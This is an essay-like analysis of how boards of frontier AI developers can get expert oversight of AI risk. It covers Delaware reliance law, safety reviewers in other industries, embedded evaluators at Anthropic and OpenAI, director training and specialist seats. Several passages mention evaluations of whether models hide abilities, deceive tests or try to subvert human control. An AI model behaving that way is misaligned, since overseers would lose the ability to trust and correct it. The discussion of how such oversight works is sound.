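Section 141(e) of Delaware's company law encourages boards to take advice. Directors are "fully protected" when they rely in good faith on company officers, employees or outside experts (Gesser, Juergens and Regner, *Board Oversight of AI*, 2026). The company must have selected an outside expert with reasonable care, and the directors must reasonably believe that the subject is within the expert's competence. According to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Experts and the Defense of Reliance in Delaware Corporate Law* (2018), good faith is the most important and trickiest of these conditions.

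In *Brehm v. Eisner* (2000), a case about a departing Disney president's severance pay, the Delaware Supreme Court listed ways for shareholders to overcome this defence. For example, they can show that the directors did not rely on the expert or chose the expert carelessly, or that the problem was so obvious that overlooking it was grossly negligent whatever the expert said. A board that hired its usual accounting firm to decide whether a model was hiding its abilities might struggle to show that it had chosen carefully.

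The protection is also weaker for directors who know the subject as well as their adviser does, as Salvatore Muoio did in *Emerging Communications*. A board of generalists with a reputable adviser may therefore be safer in court than a specialist who doubts the adviser and stays silent.

Uebler (2020), in *Reinterpreting Section 141(e) of Delaware's General Corporation Law*, argues that directors with a personal interest in a decision should have the same defence. Judging by the title, this is a new interpretation, so such directors may not be able to count on it.

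Directors also have to watch for their adviser's conflicts of interest. When the ambulance company Rural/Metro sold itself in 2011, its adviser, the bank RBC, also hoped to earn fees by lending to the buyer. The Delaware Court of Chancery found in 2014 that the directors had breached their duties, partly by failing to supervise the bank, and later ordered RBC to pay about $76 million. The law firm Skadden (2014) warned that a footnote in the ruling left conscientious directors with inadequate protection. The concern seems to be that a court could damage directors' reputations by finding that they had breached their duty, even if they owed no money.

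### Safety reviewers in refineries, nuclear power and aviation

After the Baker panel reported on the Texas City explosion, BP's board appointed one of the panel's members, Duane Wilson, as an independent expert to monitor the company's progress and report to the directors. His brief covered only BP's US refineries. He was still in the role in April 2010, when an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon, a rig drilling a well for BP, killed 11 workers. A director with the same knowledge could have asked about drilling as well, though there is no way to know whether the answers would have prevented the accident.

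Companies that run US nuclear plants review each other through the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which they founded in 1979 after the accident at Three Mile Island. INPO's teams include staff from other companies' plants, and it gives its confidential evaluations to the top managers of the company under review. It had criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years before the US regulator shut it in March 1987, after finding that operators had slept on duty. In early 1988 the company's directors received a severe letter from INPO about its management, and the president and chief executive both soon left. The shutdown had already put the directors under pressure, so the letter may not have been decisive. But INPO's earlier warnings, though correct, evidently achieved little while they stayed with the managers being criticised.

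Congress ordered an expert review of Boeing's safety culture after the 737 Max crashes. The review panel interviewed more than 250 people and reported in February 2024 that senior managers and other staff had very different views of that culture. The panel worked for the Federal Aviation Administration rather than for Boeing's board, and it published its report, so Boeing could not choose which findings to share.

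### METR's team at Anthropic

In October 2026 Anthropic began giving a METR team much of the access its own staff have. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives public accountability as the reason. The company cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help criminals or competitors, so it lets evaluators see the evidence and publish reasoned conclusions. METR therefore works mainly for the public and is not an adviser to the board.

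EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees have equipment, workspace and internal tools from Anthropic, and that their access is similar to that of its own risk assessment teams. Anthropic cannot veto their findings, although it could have vetoed the earlier review by Jurkovic and colleagues. It can require redactions in categories agreed beforehand, but it also decides whether a passage belongs in one of them.

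Anthropic heavily redacted METR's November assessment. METR was free to disclose this, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. It also said that some of the redactions were hard even to describe without revealing what they covered. The public therefore has to take part of the assessment on trust.

Anthropic says evaluators need expertise and independence, and should not own shares in the company they evaluate. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is too small and too close to Anthropic to be a check on it. METR had disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges thinks an accounting firm with comparable ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit.

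Gyges wrote in September, and in November METR publicly criticised Anthropic's account of how fast its research was accelerating, so the ties did not keep METR silent. Gyges's other objection is harder to answer. Anthropic has compared the evaluators to the examiners who work inside large banks, but a bank cannot dismiss its examiners, whereas Anthropic could withdraw any authority METR has.

### Four evaluators at OpenAI

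OpenAI used to have more control over what outside testers published. According to *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), OpenAI reviewed and approved their publications for confidentiality and accuracy. Its contracts treated the outputs of unreleased models as confidential. OpenAI offered to pay all testers, whatever they found, though some declined.

In September 2026 Sam Altman promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, named four organisations: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Their terms are narrower than Altman's promise. The next table compares two of them with METR's arrangement at Anthropic.

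| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team and period | Six people, no end date announced | Six people for four months | Staff approved by OpenAI, for six weeks |
| Subject | Risk assessment in general | Whether models try to subvert human control, and whether anyone would notice | How well OpenAI's alignment tests catch deception and similar behaviour |
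| Access | Similar to the company's own risk assessors | Selected models, training data, monitoring records and employees | A handful of models, including their raw reasoning, and selected tests |
| Limits on publication | Redactions in agreed categories | Redactions of confidential information, and restrictions on using what employees say | Redactions of non-public information, and no results on internal-only models |

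Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says Apollo's right to publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work is essential. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the terms in more detail. OpenAI may not ask for a redaction just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish something it learned from an employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it another way. For example, if an engineer mentioned that a monitoring system had been switched off for a week, Apollo would have to find the gap in the records or ask OpenAI to confirm it. If OpenAI refused, Apollo could report the refusal.

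OpenAI's protocols also provide for disclosure periods, which let the company ask evaluators to delay publication. A delay can protect the public if a report describes a weakness that attackers could use. It can also make a finding useless for a decision the company makes in the meantime.

METR's first project at OpenAI is to look for misbehaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training in which a model is rewarded for completing tasks. METR can set its own priorities within the agreed access. Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will publish some findings, but its main audience is OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz thinks this arrangement looks much like contract work. He also cites a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down.

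Safety researchers told NPR that OpenAI's new safety programme fell far short of what was promised (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, objected that none of the evaluators could read OpenAI's internal messages and that only two seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. If an employee without prior approval contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet and that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees.

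### Whether the reports reach directors

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes an unusually direct route to the board. The Safety and Security Committee will receive the full, unredacted report, including results on internal-only models that Transluce may not publish. Transluce can also take disputes about access or redactions to the committee. Transluce accepts no payment from OpenAI, which covers only computing and facilities. It will also publish what access it requested and whether OpenAI agreed.

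Not For Private Gain (2026), a group that campaigns over OpenAI's restructuring, notes that the committee can act on what it reads by requiring measures to reduce a risk. The group also notes that OpenAI's for-profit company must consider only its mission when making safety decisions. The pilot was due to start in early December 2026, so it has not yet shown how the committee responds to an unwelcome finding.

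It is less clear whether METR's unredacted findings go directly to Anthropic's board or to the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Directors can read the public reports and ask managers for the rest. But they have to know that something is missing before they can ask for it, and they may not get it in time for a decision. Anthropic could easily solve this by having METR deliver its full reports to the directors and trustees on the day that managers receive them.

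An auditor can give a brief opinion because everyone knows roughly what an audit involves. But Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, points out that no settled methods exist for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control. Directors therefore learn little from an evaluator's overall judgment that a risk is low unless they also see the evidence and the reasoning. Cotra's main conclusion is that the evidence should be public so that other researchers can develop better standards, which even a thorough confidential report to the board does not achieve.

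### What directors' courses cover

General courses for directors teach law, accounts, strategy and risk. The main course of the Australian Institute of Company Directors takes about five days and ends with an assessment. India requires many new independent directors to pass an online multiple-choice test, with a pass mark of 50% and no limit on attempts. Companies listed on the New York Stock Exchange must adopt guidelines that address directors' continuing education, but the exchange sets no minimum number of hours.

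Training in AI is newer and less common. According to Axios, the National Association of Corporate Directors (NACD) found that only 17% of boards had an AI education plan for directors and 6% had a committee dedicated to AI. Axios also cites a McKinsey survey in which 66% of directors said their boards had little or no knowledge or experience of AI. The 17% figure measures how many boards had a plan, so it does not show how many hours directors studied or what they learned.

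The NACD is now introducing certificates in AI oversight. NACD's *Director Essentials*, a guide for boards, covers the basics of AI and the main subjects that need directors' attention. It also advises boards to question managers more often and in greater depth. This is useful preparation for overseeing a company that uses AI, but a frontier developer's directors also need to know how a capability evaluation can go wrong.

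Boards are interested in training partly because they recruit few directors with technology experience. Corporate Board Member's *Boards May Need To ‘Build’ Their Own AI-Literate Candidates* cites figures from the search firm Heidrick & Struggles showing that only 19% of the directors who joined Fortune 500 boards in 2025 had ever worked in the technology sector, and 6% had been a chief technology, information or data officer. The article suggests choosing several directors to become AI-literate, putting them on a committee that deals with AI, and hiring an outside firm to teach them.

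It is sensible for directors to be trained by someone from outside the company. Some boards in the interviews on cybersecurity oversight had learned about security from the officer they were supposed to supervise. Directors of an AI company who learned about evaluations only from its own researchers would probably pick up the researchers' assumptions.

### Does training change decisions?

Little public evidence shows that directors' courses change how boards decide. Comparing boards with and without training would introduce selection bias, because boards that arrange a course probably already take the subject more seriously. Exams at the end of a course test only what directors remember at the time.

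Researchers could get better evidence from an experiment. They could randomly assign half of a group of directors to take a course, wait six months, and then give everyone the same mock board paper with a hidden flaw, such as an appendix showing that testers allowed the model only one attempt at each task. If 20% of the untrained directors noticed the flaw and 45% of the trained ones did, the course would have improved their ability to notice a risk. To test whether directors also pursue a risk, the researchers could have an actor play a chief executive who gives a confident but evasive answer, and count how many directors ask again.

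Directors can learn some of what they need in an afternoon, such as why 3,000 successful tests do not rule out rare failures, or how to read an estimate with a margin of error. It takes much longer to learn to judge whether an index suits its purpose or whether a list of security controls has a gap, and that knowledge also goes out of date. A course that taught directors to rely on Anthropic's most concrete tests would have been misleading by August 2026, when those tests no longer detected improvements.

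### The case against a specialist seat

Gesser and colleagues, partners at the law firm Debevoise & Plimpton, argue that most companies should think carefully before reserving a board seat for an AI expert. They say that qualified candidates without conflicts of interest are scarce, that other directors may defer to the expert, and that the appointment could raise the question of why the board has no expert in cybersecurity, politics or the environment. They suggest relying on managers and outside advisers instead and ensuring that every director has basic AI literacy, though they would not discourage a company from appointing a good candidate if it finds one.

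Corporate Board Member's *5 Reasons Your Board Doesn’t Need An AI Specialist* takes a firmer position and recommends investing in the whole board's AI literacy instead of adding a specialist. One reason it gives is that every director needs to follow changes in AI regulation.

These arguments are much stronger for a supermarket chain than for a frontier AI company. Gesser and colleagues themselves say that AI is fundamental enough to require an expert director at only a very small percentage of companies, and Anthropic and OpenAI clearly belong in that group. Their worries about deference and conflicts do apply to frontier companies, but also to the alternatives. Directors can defer to a consultant, and many consultants want to sell more work. (Law firms such as Debevoise also advise boards for a living.)

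The usual reply is that a board without expertise cannot choose an adviser well or question the advice. Suppose two firms offer to check whether a model has crossed a threshold. One would run five well-known benchmarks in two weeks for $100,000. The other wants three months, $1 million and access to the training records. A board of generalists could easily choose the first because it is quicker and the benchmarks sound familiar, without knowing that recent models solve nearly all the tasks in those benchmarks. The firm would then truthfully report that the new model scored about the same as the last one, even if the new model had crossed the threshold.

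A board doesn't always need an expert director to choose a good adviser. Boards without a lawyer manage to hire competent lawyers, because licences, rankings and past cases help them choose. Advice on AI safety has fewer such signs of quality. Irene Solaiman, policy chief of the AI company Hugging Face, warned that inconsistent methods make evaluations hard to compare, EconoTimes reports. She also noted that an evaluator who tests only the model may miss what it can do with other software built around it. Until there are accepted standards, a board needs someone who can judge the adviser's methods, either a director or a second adviser who reviews the first one's work.

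### Comparing a director, an adviser and training

| | Specialist director | Adviser hired by the board | Training for current directors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vote | One | None | The directors keep their votes |
| Access | All board papers, and the right to raise any subject | Depends on the contract, but can include models and raw test records | Unchanged, though directors may ask for better information |
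| Independence | May have shares, former colleagues or another employer | Depends on who chooses, pays and can dismiss the adviser | Unchanged, unless the company's managers do the teaching |
| Currency of knowledge | Fades unless the director keeps working in the field | High if the adviser still tests new models | Fades quickly without repeat courses |
| Cost | Often over $300,000 a year at a large US company, much of it in shares | Varies widely with the amount of work | Fees and a few days of each director's time |

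An adviser can know a model far better than a part-time director does. One Transluce employee who works full-time for six weeks will spend about 240 hours on OpenAI's alignment tests, roughly as long as many outside directors spend on all of a company's business in a year. But the adviser then leaves, and the directors have to check whether managers fixed any problems the adviser found.

A director's vote matters most when managers and the outside adviser disagree. The adviser can recommend more tests, but only a director can propose a delay and vote for it. Training may change how several directors vote, which a single specialist on the board often cannot do.

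A board can combine specialist directors, outside advisers and director training. A specialist director could write the adviser's brief and judge the methods, the adviser could do the testing that part-time directors have no time for, and trained colleagues could understand enough to disagree with both. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee is close to this arrangement, because Zico Kolter and Paul Christiano are well qualified to read an unredacted report on alignment tests. Anthropic's evaluators have broader access to the company, but none of its outside directors is an AI safety researcher. If its board received METR's full findings, the director best able to interpret them would be Dario Amodei, the chief executive whom the board supervises.
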